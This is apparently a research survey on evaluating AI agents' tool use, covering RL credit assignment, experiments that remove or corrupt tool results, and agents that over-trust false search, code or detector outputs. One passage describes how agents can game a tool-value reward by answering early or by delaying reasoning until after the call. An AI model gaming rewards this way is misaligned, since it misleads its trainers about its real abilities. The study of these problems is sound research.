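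During RL, the training software interrupts the agent just before it calls a tool and makes it answer immediately. After the agent has received the tool's result and reasoned about it, the software asks again. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0. The value of the call is the second score minus the first. If the agent misreads a street sign at first but reads it correctly after zooming in, the call is worth 1 − (−1) = 2.

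This value determines which parts of the attempt get credit or blame for the final answer:

| Answer before the call | Answer after the call | Value | Which part gets credit or blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 2 | The whole attempt gets credit |
| Right | Wrong | −2 | The call and the later reasoning get blame |
| Right | Right | 0 | Only the reasoning before the call gets credit |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | Only the reasoning before the call gets blame |

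An agent that searches for a figure it already knows would therefore get no answer credit for the search, whereas ordinary GRPO would reward every token. A second signal, with a much smaller weight, compares the call's value with the group's average. It slightly penalises a redundant call if other attempts in the group made helpful ones. If every call in the group is redundant, all the values are zero and the agent has no incentive to stop making them.

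The method does not show that the agent used the tool's result. The second answer follows both the tool's output and more reasoning, and the reasoning alone might have corrected the mistake. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they measure the combined value of the call and the subsequent reasoning. Toolformer's filter was stricter in this respect because it also compared each call with the same call without a result.

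Subtracting the first score prevents one kind of cheating. When Feng and colleagues added the two scores instead, the agent could raise its reward by writing the answer early, so that both forced answers were correct. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 67.5% with the sum and 72.0% with the difference. But with the difference, an agent could raise its reward by putting off its reasoning until after the call, so that its first answer is wrong and the call appears to have helped. This would erode the pre-call reasoning that seemed to help in *PRIOR*. The published training curves show accuracy, response length and the variety of the agent's output, none of which would reveal such a change.

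The trained agent averaged 68.1% on 12 benchmarks, compared with 63.7% for the best other image-reading agent of similar size. This lead includes the effect of the new SFT data. Within TACO, directing answer credit instead of spreading it over the whole attempt raised the five-benchmark average from 70.0% to 72.0%.

Feng and colleagues say that the agent learned to use tools only when they help, but they publish no call counts and no test with the tools withheld. They infer the change from response length, which fell from about 720 to 640 tokens during training, and from faster answers. On V*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures, the agent took 2.3 seconds per question and its closest rival took 3.6. Shorter reasoning could produce both effects without a change in the number of calls. Nearly all the attempts in their experiments contained a single call, so the results are weak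 evidence about agents that make long series of calls.

One of their sample trajectories shows how hard it is to judge from the outside whether an agent needed a tool. The agent is given a table of how much six dogs eat and has to find one dog's share of the total. It writes that it can read the table without processing the image, then runs Python to add the six numbers and simplify the fraction. The answer, 16/197, is correct. The call might have prevented a mistake, or it might have repeated a sum the agent could do alone. Only another attempt without the tool could show which.

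## Experiments that take the tools away

Retesting an agent without its tools shows how much its accuracy depends on them. Jiang and colleagues did this with their LoRA-tuned code-repair agent, which lost only 1.4 points when it could no longer consult a stronger model. The most detailed experiments of this kind use image-reading agents trained with RL.

If accuracy stays the same without tools, either the calls made little difference or they corrected and caused errors about equally often. If accuracy falls, the tools were probably helping, though an agent trained with tools may also do badly without them just because the situation is unfamiliar. Researchers can therefore add a comparison with a separate model trained on similar data that contains no tool calls. This control is also imperfect, since the two models usually differ in more than whether they were trained with tools.

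### Two image-reading agents without their tools

Guo and colleagues made both comparisons for Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two open agents that write code to process images or do calculations. They used 15 benchmarks covering photographs, text in images, charts and mathematics. In the tool-free condition, they instructed the agents in the prompt to reason in text and not to write code.

The separate model, called the Pure-Text Reasoner, started as Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It was first fine-tuned on 53,000 of DeepEyesV2's SFT examples, in which a larger model had replaced the tool steps with written reasoning. It was then trained with GRPO on 30,000 of DeepEyesV2's RL examples.

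Removing the tools lowered some scores and raised others. These five benchmarks show the range:

| Benchmark | DeepEyesV2 with tools | DeepEyesV2 without | Thyme with tools | Thyme without | Pure-Text Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* (small details) | 82.2% | 80.6% | 82.7% | 83.8% | 83.2% |
| TreeBench (complex scenes) | 41.5% | 33.1% | 38.8% | 37.5% | 42.2% |
| ChartQA (charts) | 88.1% | 83.3% | 87.7% | 87.2% | 83.4% |
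| MathVerse (mathematics) | 52.2% | 48.6% | 47.3% | 41.6% | 51.6% |
| WeMath (mathematics) | 37.8% | 43.1% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 46.3% |

An agent could get similar scores with and without tools but solve different questions each time. Guo and colleagues therefore took the questions that each agent solved with tools and checked how many the other settings also solved. The tool-free agent, the Pure-Text Reasoner or both also solved 93.2% of these questions for DeepEyesV2 and 96.0% for Thyme.

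Counting a question as solved without tools if either setting solves it allows two chances at each question. The results for individual benchmarks imply that DeepEyesV2 alone, without its tools, solved about 85% of the questions it had solved with them, and Thyme about 91%. The models probably missed some of the rest by chance, since a model often gets a hard question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

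Thyme's overlap is weak evidence about its tool calls because it called a tool on only 804 of about 28,000 questions, while DeepEyesV2 called one on nearly all of them. Most of Thyme's correct answers "with tools" therefore involved no tool, so the comparison is mostly between two tool-free attempts.

The overlap also varied with the task. Only 0.7% of the problems DeepEyesV2 solved on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, went unsolved in both tool-free settings, compared with 25.7% on MathVision, a hard mathematics benchmark.

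### What the calls changed

To look at the calls themselves, Guo and colleagues took only the questions on which an agent had called a tool and compared its answers with those it gave without tools:

| Outcome | Answer without tools | Answer with a call | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness preserved | Right | Right | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Failure unrepaired | Wrong | Wrong | 29.0% | 20.3% |
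| Error corrected | Wrong | Right | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Error introduced | Right | Wrong | 9.4% | 4.0% |

DeepEyesV2 lost as many correct answers as it gained. The result was similar with the Pure-Text Reasoner as the reference instead, with 9.6% of errors corrected and 10.4% introduced.

Thyme's results were more favourable in mathematics than overall. On the 123 mathematics questions where it called a tool, 22.0% of answers (about 27) changed from wrong to right and 3.3% (about four) changed from right to wrong. The sample is small, but it suggests that an agent that seldom calls tools may call them where they help.

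Guo and colleagues also had a language model judge what each call contributed, and people checked 40% of its judgments. Most of DeepEyesV2's calls on charts and on text in images only confirmed what the agent had already worked out. On photographs, 63.7% of the calls failed or contributed nothing. Calls were more useful in mathematics, where 40.4% supplied new, correct information that the agent used.

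Even a tool call that contributes something may be unnecessary. Without tools, DeepEyesV2 could still solve 59.7% of the questions where its calls had contributed something. The calls on the other 40.3% are the most likely to have been both needed and used.

### Keeping only the call or only its result

Guo and colleagues also edited finished trajectories to separate the effect of writing a call from the effect of its result. In one version they kept the agent's code and replaced the result with an empty placeholder, and in the other they deleted the code and kept the result. The agent then gave a new final answer.

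They measured how often each version matched the unedited agent, counting a match when both were right or both were wrong:

| Agent and task | No tools | Call only | Result only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyesV2, photographs | 82.9% | 90.0% | 82.8% |
| DeepEyesV2, text in images | 90.7% | 93.9% | 92.8% |
| DeepEyesV2, charts | 83.3% | 90.8% | 85.8% |
| DeepEyesV2, mathematics | 76.8% | 82.9% | 77.7% |
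| Thyme, photographs | 92.4% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Thyme, text in images | 95.9% | 96.5% | 99.0% |
| Thyme, charts | 93.0% | 95.9% | 96.3% |
| Thyme, mathematics | 84.8% | 88.8% | 89.6% |

DeepEyesV2's behavior stayed closer to normal when it kept the tool call but lost the result than when it kept the result but lost the call. Its scores followed the same pattern. On MathVerse, it scored 52.2% with the full trajectory, 48.0% with only the call and 40.2% with only the result.

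This evidence that DeepEyesV2 responds to the form of a call may be weaker than it looks, because the code may also contain reasoning. To answer a question about a chart, an agent might write in its code the numbers it has read and the formula it plans to apply. Deleting the code would then remove more of the agent's reasoning than deleting the result, which is only the last step.

Thyme matched its usual behaviour slightly better when it had only the tool's result. The difference was clearest on questions about text in images, where it called a tool on about one question in eight. It called a tool on less than 1% of mathematics questions, yet over 10% of its outcomes on them changed in both versions, so most of those changes must have another cause, such as ordinary variation between attempts.

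The two agents differ in their training, how they use code, and how often they call tools. Guo and colleagues did not test which of these differences explains the contrast.

They conclude that the agents learned patterns of tool calling more reliably than abilities that depend on tools. The results on these benchmarks support this well for DeepEyesV2, but less well for Thyme, which made too few calls to have learned much of a calling habit.

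Telling a model in the prompt not to use tools also changes more than its tool calls. Thyme scored 5.7 points lower on MathVerse without tools, a loss of over 200 questions, but it had called a tool on only 48 when tools were allowed. The instruction not to write code must therefore have changed many answers that never involved a tool. Without tools, DeepEyesV2 wrote more on five of the six mathematics benchmarks and less on every other benchmark. On MathVision it averaged 1,626 tokens without tools and 904 with them, so the tool may have saved work there even when it was not essential.

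The Pure-Text Reasoner is not an exact counterpart either. A different model rewrote its SFT examples, and its RL training used fewer than half of DeepEyesV2's examples. Guo and colleagues use it only as a reference for what a model can learn without tool calls.

### What RL with a zoom tool improves

RL with tools can improve an agent's tool use, but it can also make the underlying model better at the task. To separate these effects, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, tested image-reading agents throughout training, with and without their only tool, which cropped and enlarged part of an image. The agents used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no earlier training with the tool, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which had some. The researchers trained the language part of each model using GRPO with an outcome-only reward.

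At any point in training, let G be accuracy with the tool minus accuracy without it. Then

change in accuracy with the tool = change in accuracy without it + change in G.

Ma and colleagues call the first part intrinsic and the second tool-induced. Average accuracy on six benchmarks changed as follows:

| Model | Without the tool, before RL | Without the tool, after RL | With the tool, before RL | With the tool, after RL |
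|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.4% | 63.4% | 41.9% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.0% | 69.3% | 61.2% | 74.2% |

Qwen2.5-VL gained about 23 points with the tool, of which 15 were intrinsic and eight tool-induced. Qwen3-VL gained 13 points with the tool and 16 without it, so the tool's advantage shrank by about three points. The tool still added almost five points at the end.

Ma and colleagues also calculated the tool's share of all the change during training, which was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL. This measure counts both increases and decreases in G. Qwen3-VL's 0.22 therefore reflects a shrinking advantage and does not mean that better tool use produced 22% of its improvement.

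The intrinsic gain did not depend on having a tool during RL. Ma and colleagues trained the same models with and without the tool, then tested them without it. The models trained without the tool reached 64.4% and 67.8% accuracy, close to the 63.6% and 68.1% for those trained with it.

To explain the changes in G, they divide it into four parts:

G = call gain + schema gain − call harm − schema harm.

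Call gain is the share of questions that the model gets wrong without the tool and right after calling it. Call harm is the reverse. The schema terms cover answers that change when the tool is available but the model does not call it, perhaps because the tool's description in the prompt affects its reasoning.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without a tool. With the tool available, it corrects eight of its 40 wrong answers, six by calling the tool and two without a call. It also gets four of the original 60 wrong, three because of calls and one without a call. G is then 6 + 2 − 3 − 1 = 4 percentage points.

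Each part can be broken down further. Call gain, for instance, is

P(fail) × P(call | fail) × P(right | call, fail),

where "fail" means that the model gets the question wrong without the tool. This separates how many failures there are, how often the model calls the tool on them, and how often those calls succeed.

RL mostly made tool calls less harmful. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL got the answer wrong after 39.8% of its calls on questions it could solve without tools. After training, the rate was 4.4%. For Qwen3-VL, it fell from 15.7% to 6.8%.

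On questions the models could not solve without the tool, the success rate of tool calls changed much less, from 9.7% to 13.2% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 41.1% to 36.6% for Qwen3-VL. This set of questions became harder during training, because the models learned to solve the easier ones without the tool. But the success rate also improved little on the questions that the models failed without the tool both before and after training.

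Ma and colleagues inspected 100 persistent failures in which Qwen2.5-VL made no tool call, and judged that it should have called the tool in 82 of them. In another 99 failures, the model did call the tool, but it cropped the wrong area in 52 and gave a wrong answer despite a suitable crop in 37.

They also found that a tool's apparent value can depend greatly on how researchers remove it. Leaving the tool's description in the prompt but forbidding its use reduced Qwen3-VL's accuracy before RL from 53.0% to 40.0%. Compared with that lower figure, the tool would seem to add 21 points instead of eight.

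### The tool-use tax

Before RL, Qwen2.5-VL did worse with the zoom tool than without it. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) call this kind of loss a "tool-use tax" and try to find its source in text models. They tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-mini without further fine-tuning, so the results do not show what LoRA or agent training would do.

One test used GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, with a calculator as the only tool. Zhang and colleagues added related but irrelevant material to many of the problems. They then compared four conditions, each adding one part of the tool-calling process:

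| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary written reasoning | 85.4% | 91.4% | 90.7% |
| Prompt in tool-calling format, no tool | 84.8% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| Calls allowed, but the tool does nothing | 30.6% | 50.9% | 48.8% |
| Working calculator | 52.1% | 75.8% | 76.6% |

The differences between successive rows measure the effects of the prompt format, the calling protocol and the tool's execution. For Qwen3-4B, these were −0.6, −54.2 and +21.4 points, a net loss of 33.4. The working calculator helped all three models, but not enough to offset the loss from the calling protocol.

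The split between protocol and execution depends on the dummy tool. An agent that expects a number and gets nothing useful may be confused by the reply, so some of the 54-point loss may come from that confusion rather than from the protocol. This would change the split but not the net loss.

The gap was even larger on the original GSM8K problems, where Qwen3-4B scored 91.0% with written reasoning and 51.2% with the calculator, so the irrelevant material does not explain the loss either.

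The working calculator mostly restored answers that the models could already find without it. Qwen3-4B solved 673 problems with the working calculator but not with the dummy one, and it solved 603 of them (89.6%) by written reasoning alone. For the other two models, the shares were 94.0% and 95.4%.

Much of the tax seems avoidable. Most of Qwen3-4B's failed attempts contained too few successful calculator steps to finish the problem. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide when the agent should take another step before answering, which raised the agent's accuracy from 50.6% to 69.1% on a held-out set. The tax was also far smaller on HotpotQA, with a net loss of 0.6 to 2.5 points. HotpotQA questions require facts from several passages, and the agents had tools to search for and read them.

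### Checking an answer that is already right

A tool call that only confirms an answer can still be prudent, because an agent can't know in advance which of its answers are wrong. Labelling all such calls superficial would penalise sensible checking.

A checking habit should, however, correct more errors than it introduces. DeepEyesV2's calls did this on ChartQA, where 8.8% of answers changed from wrong to right and 3.8% from right to wrong. On WeMath, 9.4% changed from wrong to right and 13.0% from right to wrong. Over all 15 benchmarks, the agent's checks added text without improving accuracy. Some calls, such as the one that reloaded the photograph of the glove, also can't check anything.

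A trained text agent provides further evidence that many confirmations are unnecessary. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) trained the agent using reinforcement learning with a learned estimate of its chance of success. Each step gets credit for how much it changes that estimate, so a search that adds nothing gets almost no credit.

On questions the model could answer from memory, one study's 7-billion-parameter agent used tools 53% less often than an agent trained by a standard method, and its accuracy was 9.8 points higher. The training may also have improved its reasoning and reading, so the higher accuracy does not prove that the skipped searches were harmful. But the result does show that an agent can skip many searches without losing accuracy.

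Checking an answer with a tool can be useful even when the answer stays the same, because a user has better grounds for trusting it if two independent methods agree. Guo and colleagues did not measure the agents' confidence, so some of the tool calls whose removal left the answer unchanged may have been useful checks of this kind.

### Tools as scaffolding during training

*Diversity Over Frequency* (Kim, Tan and Kim, 2026) argues that tools can also act as scaffolding, helping a model learn and then becoming unnecessary. Kim, Tan and Kim used RL to train Mini-o3, an image-reading agent with a zoom tool, on questions about the positions of objects in three-dimensional space. At the start of training, Mini-o3 called the tool in about 20% of attempts.

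Some runs gave a bonus for correct answers that used the tool. Others encouraged variety in the agent's output by rewarding higher entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens:

| Training | Attempts with a call at the end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | About 2% | 59.2% |
| Tool banned | 0% | 58.1% |
| Bonus for using the tool | 100% | 59.9% |
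| Encouraged variety | About 3% | 62.9% |
| Encouraged variety, tool banned | 0% | 57.8% |

Encouraging variety helped only when the agent had access to the tool during training. Encouraging it for just the first 60 steps was enough to reach 62.5%. Kim and colleagues conclude that zooming in on different parts of images early in training improves the agent's later reasoning without the tool.

The 1.1-point difference between ordinary RL and the ban is weak evidence, especially because Kim and colleagues do not report repeated training runs. The 5.1-point difference between the two runs that encouraged variety is more persuasive. But every run started from an agent already trained to use the tool, so the ban did not remove all the effects of that training. Ma and colleagues, who did not encourage variety, found almost no difference in tool-free accuracy between RL with and without a tool.

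If Kim and colleagues are right, some of DeepEyesV2's success without tools may come from training with them. Testing the finished agent without tools would not reveal that benefit. The benefit would be a reason to provide tools during training, but it would not mean the agent needs to call them later.

### Tasks that are impossible without tools

Removing tools has little effect on tasks that the model can already do alone, so the choice of benchmark largely determines the result. Kumar and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B five attempts at each question without tools. It failed all five on 3% of GSM8K questions, 76% of HotpotQA questions, and 93% of MuSiQue questions, which require chaining two to four facts.

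Text agents that search for facts can depend heavily on their tools. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Search-R1, an agent trained with an outcome-only reward. It answered 39.4% of questions correctly with search and 27.6% from memory, so at least 11.8 points of its score, or 30% of its correct answers, came from questions it could not answer without searching. But Search-R1 searched on every question, including those it could answer from memory, so its large benefit from search is not evidence that it could tell when a search was needed.

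For some tasks, no amount of reasoning can replace a tool. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that when a tool's output is unpredictable, a text-only model can reproduce it only by guessing, and its chance of success falls exponentially with the amount of missing information. If the answer is a random six-digit code in a file, a model that can't open the file has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it, and a one-in-a-trillion chance if the code has 12 digits.

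Physical tasks can depend on tools in a similar way. In *EvoTER* (2026), a simulated robot agent completed 92% of its trials with all its tools, 50% without its perception tools, and 40% without its planning tools. The agent could replan with the remaining tools, but this did not make up for the loss.

A large drop like this shows that the agent needs the tool, but not that it reasons well about what the tool returns. One search agent might compare several sources and reject an outdated figure, while another copies the first number it finds. Both would score close to zero without search on questions that neither can answer from memory.

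## Experiments that change what the tool returns

Researchers test whether an agent uses a tool's results by replacing them with irrelevant or wrong ones. If the agent was relying on the results, its answer should change, or at least its confidence in the answer.

However, an agent can change its answer and still use the tool badly. For example, it might abandon a correct sum for a malfunctioning calculator's result, which it should have rejected. Irrelevant results are therefore best for testing whether agents take in what the tool returns, and plausible errors are best for testing whether they judge its correctness. Most experiments with irrelevant results use image-reading agents, and most with plausible errors use text agents.

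### The returned image and the act of calling

*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* audits six open agents that can crop and enlarge parts of a picture: DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner, Mini-o3, Thyme and two sizes of Qwen3-VL. It tests the published models without further fine-tuning or added adapters.

A tool call can affect an agent's answer in two ways. The first is through the returned image, as when an agent enlarges a sign, reads it and answers accordingly. The second is through the text the agent writes when making the call, regardless of what image comes back. For example, an agent that writes that it will zoom in to confirm that a glove is rubber may become more confident that it is rubber.

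In the audit, the researchers separated these paths by removing the tool, replacing every image it returned during an attempt, or replacing a single image and keeping everything before it the same. Removing the tool provides a baseline. On the 191 questions of V\*, having the tool added nothing to DeepEyes's accuracy, 3.0 points to Thyme's, 5.5 to Mini-o3's and 6.9 to Qwen3-VL-8B's.

### Replacing every image

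In the main version of the second intervention, the agent received a crop of the right shape from a random part of the same picture. The results on V\* were:

| Agent | Accuracy without the tool | Accuracy with real crops | Accuracy with random crops | Calls per question, real crops | Calls per question, random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
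| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 1.1 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 1.1 | 6.5 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 2.1 | 9.1 |

DeepEyes called its tool about once per question and did equally well when the tool returned the wrong images. Thyme's accuracy also barely changed, but Thyme called its tool only about once every ten questions, so its result is weak evidence of how it uses images.

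Mini-o3's accuracy collapsed partly because it ran out of calls. Each agent could make 12, and an attempt that reached the limit without an answer counted as wrong. Mini-o3 often detected that a crop did not match its request and tried again, and it reached the limit in 84.8% of its attempts. When the researchers made the agents answer at the limit, accuracy rose to 36.6% for Mini-o3, 73.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 69.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B.

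The researchers attribute the remaining drop at least partly to the loss of useful visual evidence. But that loss can explain only a small part of the drop, because Mini-o3 scored 82.3% with no crops. It did far worse with a long series of irrelevant images than with none, so the images themselves must have interfered with its answers. The experiment is good evidence that Mini-o3 responds to what its tool returns, but the size of the drop greatly overstates how much the tool normally helps.

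Only the two Qwen3-VL models did much better with completely black images than with random crops. Qwen3-VL-8B's score doubled to 61.8%, while Mini-o3's fell further, to 13.6%. But Qwen3-VL-8B scored only 28.8% with images made of random coloured dots, even though that fault is also obvious. When it received a black image instead of a close-up of a food worker's glove, it mentioned a technical issue, went back to the original photograph and answered that the glove was rubber. DeepEyes received random coloured dots for the same question and did not mention them. It wrote that the glove was "indeed made of a flexible material" and also answered rubber.

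A robust model would ignore useless images but still benefit from real crops. The real crops did not improve DeepEyes's accuracy in the baseline, which counts against interpreting its steady accuracy with useless images as robustness.

### Measuring one image at a time

The third intervention measures how much a single image contributes. The researchers interrupt the agent and read the probability that it gives to each answer option. They then calculate the probability gap,

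g = P(correct option) − P(most likely wrong option),

which runs from −1 to 1. They take this reading before a call, after the call with the real crop, and after the same call with a random crop, averaging over three random crops. Visual Evidence Gain (VEG) is the change with the real crop minus the change with the random one:

VEG = (g_real − g_before) − (g_random − g_before) = g_real − g_random.

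Suppose the gap is 0.30 before a call, 0.70 after the real crop, and 0.65 after an irrelevant crop. The real crop raised the gap by 0.40, but 0.35 of that increase did not depend on what the image showed, so the VEG is 0.05.

DeepEyes's average on V\* is very close to this example:

| Agent | Average change with the real crop | Average change with a random crop | Average VEG | Calls with almost no VEG |
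|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 81% |
| Mini-o3 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 56% |

Mini-o3's average VEG is only slightly higher than DeepEyes's, although the two agents reacted very differently to random crops. Most of DeepEyes's images had almost no effect, whereas Mini-o3's often had an effect but sometimes favoured a wrong answer, so its gains and losses partly cancelled out in the average.

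For Qwen3-VL-8B, the value of a call depended on the agent's confidence before the call. It made 64% of its calls when the gap was already above 0.95, and these had an average VEG of about zero. Its other calls averaged 0.55.

VEG measures only the immediate effect on the answer. A crop that shows an agent where to look next could have a VEG of zero and still be essential to the attempt. The comparison also needs a fair substitute for the tool's real output, which is easy to produce for a cropping tool, where a random crop can serve, but harder for a search engine or code interpreter.

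*CodeV* (2025) uses a simpler check that needs no altered images. For each question that an agent answered correctly on V\*, it checks whether any of the agent's crops contained the object the question was about. In some cases none did, so the agent could not have got the answer from the crops. Even when a crop does contain the object, the agent may not have used it.

### Sorting whole attempts

The audit then sorts each attempt into one of four groups, using these rules in order:

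1. An attempt with no tool call is "no call".
2. If the gap was above 0.95 before the first call, or no image in the attempt had a VEG of at least 0.01, the attempt is "calling without looking".
3. If the agent kept calling after the gap had passed 0.95, or used up its calls, the attempt is "looking without planning".
4. Any other attempt is "calibrated".

On V\*, the groups had these shares:

| Agent | No call | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated |
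|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% | 58.6% | 4.2% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% | 70.7% | 3.1% | 20.9% |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% | 34.6% | 9.9% | 45.0% |

"Calling without looking" combines two different faults. An agent may call the tool when it is already almost certain of the right answer, or it may be unsure and fail to use the image it gets back. The published figures roughly separate the two. Qwen3-VL-8B was already above the 0.95 threshold in about 125 of its 135 attempts in this group, compared with about 56 of 139 for DeepEyes. Qwen3-VL-8B therefore usually kept its answer because it was already almost certain of the right one, while DeepEyes was more often unsure and did not use the image.

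The label also applies to some attempts in which the agent did look. VEG measures movement towards the correct answer, so an image that moves the agent towards a wrong answer has a negative VEG, and an attempt with only that image counts as "calling without looking". This affects DeepEyes little, because only about 5% of its calls had a clearly negative VEG.

The text agents wrote before calling the tool supports the grouping. Agents stated their final answer before the call in about 58% of the attempts labelled "calling without looking", compared with about 28% of the calibrated attempts.

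The audit's main conclusion is that most of the tool's benefit comes from the calibrated attempts. Each group's contribution is its share of attempts multiplied by its average difference in accuracy with and without the tool. Calibrated attempts contributed 3.5 points of Qwen3-VL-4B's 4.4-point gain and 3.3 points of Mini-o3's 5.5-point gain. For Qwen3-VL-8B they contributed 7.6 points, but the total gain was only 6.9 because the other groups' combined contribution was negative.

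Mini-o3's gains are concentrated in calibrated attempts mostly because that group is large. The tool raised its accuracy by 7.3 points in calibrated attempts, but also by 5.5 points in those labelled "calling without looking" and 5.9 in those labelled "looking without planning". The difference is much larger for Qwen3-VL-8B, whose accuracy rose by 36.2 points in calibrated attempts and fell by 0.3 in "calling without looking".

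The gains are also concentrated in the calibrated group partly because of how that group is defined. A calibrated attempt must start with room for improvement and include an image that moved the agent towards the correct answer, so the tool is bound to look helpful there. The share of attempts in each group is therefore more informative than the concentration of gains in one group.

Some of those shares depend on the thresholds more than others. When the researchers varied the 0.95 threshold from 0.80 to 0.99, Mini-o3's calibrated share ranged from 33.0% to 52.4%, but DeepEyes's share of "calling without looking" stayed between 71.7% and 73.3%. DeepEyes also had the highest share of such attempts, 85.6%, on HR-Bench-4K, a set of 800 questions about high-resolution pictures.

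### Calls that are both needed and used

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a VLM Look?*, measure separately whether each call was needed and whether the agent used what it returned. For multiple-choice questions, their score is the probability that the agent gives to the correct option. A call's decision value is the score after the real crop minus the score if the agent answers immediately. Its evidence value is the score after the real crop minus the average score after random crops. They label a call "spurious" unless both values exceed a small margin that allows for chance variation.

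A call can pass this test by making the agent more confident in an answer it already had, so sensible checking does not automatically count as spurious. Even so, between 47% and 84% of the calls made by published image-reading agents were spurious, averaged over three benchmarks.

Peng and colleagues also used the two values in training. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 6,960 of Mini-o3's trajectories, after which only 10% to 12% of its calls were both needed and used. They then trained it with a form of GRPO that gave 1 for a correct answer, added a bonus of up to 0.7 for useful calls in a correct attempt, and subtracted 0.05 for every other call. Because the agent could make at most six calls, a correct attempt scored at least 0.7 even if every call was useless, while a wrong attempt scored at most zero.

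The resulting agent was 6.3 to 9.4 points more accurate on the three benchmarks than one trained from the same starting point with an outcome-only reward. It made almost as many calls, 1.78 per question against 1.84, so the improvement did not come from making fewer calls. This fits the hypothesis that outcome-only rewards partly cause empty calls. Between 31% and 36% of the agent's calls were spurious, the lowest share of the agents tested, but its reward directly targeted that measure, so the higher accuracy is more independent evidence that its calls had improved.

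Harder questions can make agents depend on their crops. For *VisualNeedle*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 questions about tiny details in crowded street scenes, documents, shelves and maps. They tested nine models, including closed ones such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which the causal audit could not cover. No model answered more than 18% of the questions without tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 16.3% to 56.0% when it could crop. Chen and colleagues confirmed that success depended on the content of the crops by replacing them with black images. DeepEyes did not depend on its crops on V\*, where it could answer 83.3% of questions without a tool, but the *VisualNeedle* results show that this is not true of all agents that crop images.

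### Wrong results that replace right answers

Cropping tools return part of a picture the agent already has, while other tools return text, labels or measurements that can contradict what the agent sees. *ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent with six tools, including text recognition, object detection and depth estimation. The agent was Qwen3-VL-30B, prompted to use the tools but not fine-tuned.

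The agent had to choose an answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 tool calls. The answer changed from wrong to right in 11.8% of cases and from right to wrong in 9.9%. In the other 78.3%, the answer was right both times or wrong both times.

This test used the tools' real results, so it does not separate the effect of the result from the effect of making the call. It also misses changes in confidence and benefits that appear only later in an attempt. But skipping most of the calls did little harm. Liu and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide, from the text of the attempt and the proposed call, whether to run the tool. Even when trained on different benchmarks, it reduced calls from 2.73 to 1.00 per question, while average accuracy went from 70.8% to 71.2%. If many of the skipped calls had delayed benefits, accuracy should have fallen.

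Instructions to the agent worked less well. Telling it to use tools sparingly only reduced calls to 2.40 per question. Asking it to report whether each call was worthwhile increased calls to 5.88 per question and lowered accuracy to 60.0%.

Liu and colleagues also studied how the agent responded to wrong tool results. In 309 of the sampled calls, the agent had the right answer before it received a wrong result, and it switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%). This rate is a rough estimate, because another model judged whether the results were wrong, and two rounds of judging gave different verdicts on 35% of the sample.

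A controlled test produced a much larger effect. The agent saw a picture containing a certain object, along with a made-up detector report. It gave a 99.3% probability that the object was visible when the report listed it as present, but only 14.2% when the report listed it as absent. Instructing the agent to distrust reports that contradicted the picture raised the second figure only to 46.1%. The agent clearly used the report but gave it far too much weight.

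### Text agents that trust their tools too much

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in 14 models with text-based tools. The web-search results contained a plausible wrong answer. A second model, which summarised documents for the agent, replaced a main claim with a false one. A code interpreter returned numbers that were off by a factor of up to two, and half of them had the wrong sign.

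| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Final answers with the false content | Same, where the model was right without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Document summaries | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code interpreter | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Trusting a search engine over memory is often reasonable, especially for facts that change, but the models also gave up correct answers about facts that cannot change. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, and several switched to Albert II after reading the altered results. The code interpreter is an even clearer case of misplaced trust, because each task was a single arithmetic operation and the models could do most of them without the tool.

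Two Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of the attempts in which they adopted a false number from the code interpreter. They wrote down the correct value in 64% to 73% of those attempts. But across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated false search or code results warned the user.

Models seem more likely to accept a result when they got it by calling a tool. Six of the models adopted false numbers 40.2% of the time when the code interpreter returned them, but only 1.8% of the time when the user supplied the same numbers. The two conditions differed in conversation structure and available tools, so the label "tool result" may not explain the whole difference. For web search, the rates were similar, at 75.4% and 77.4%.

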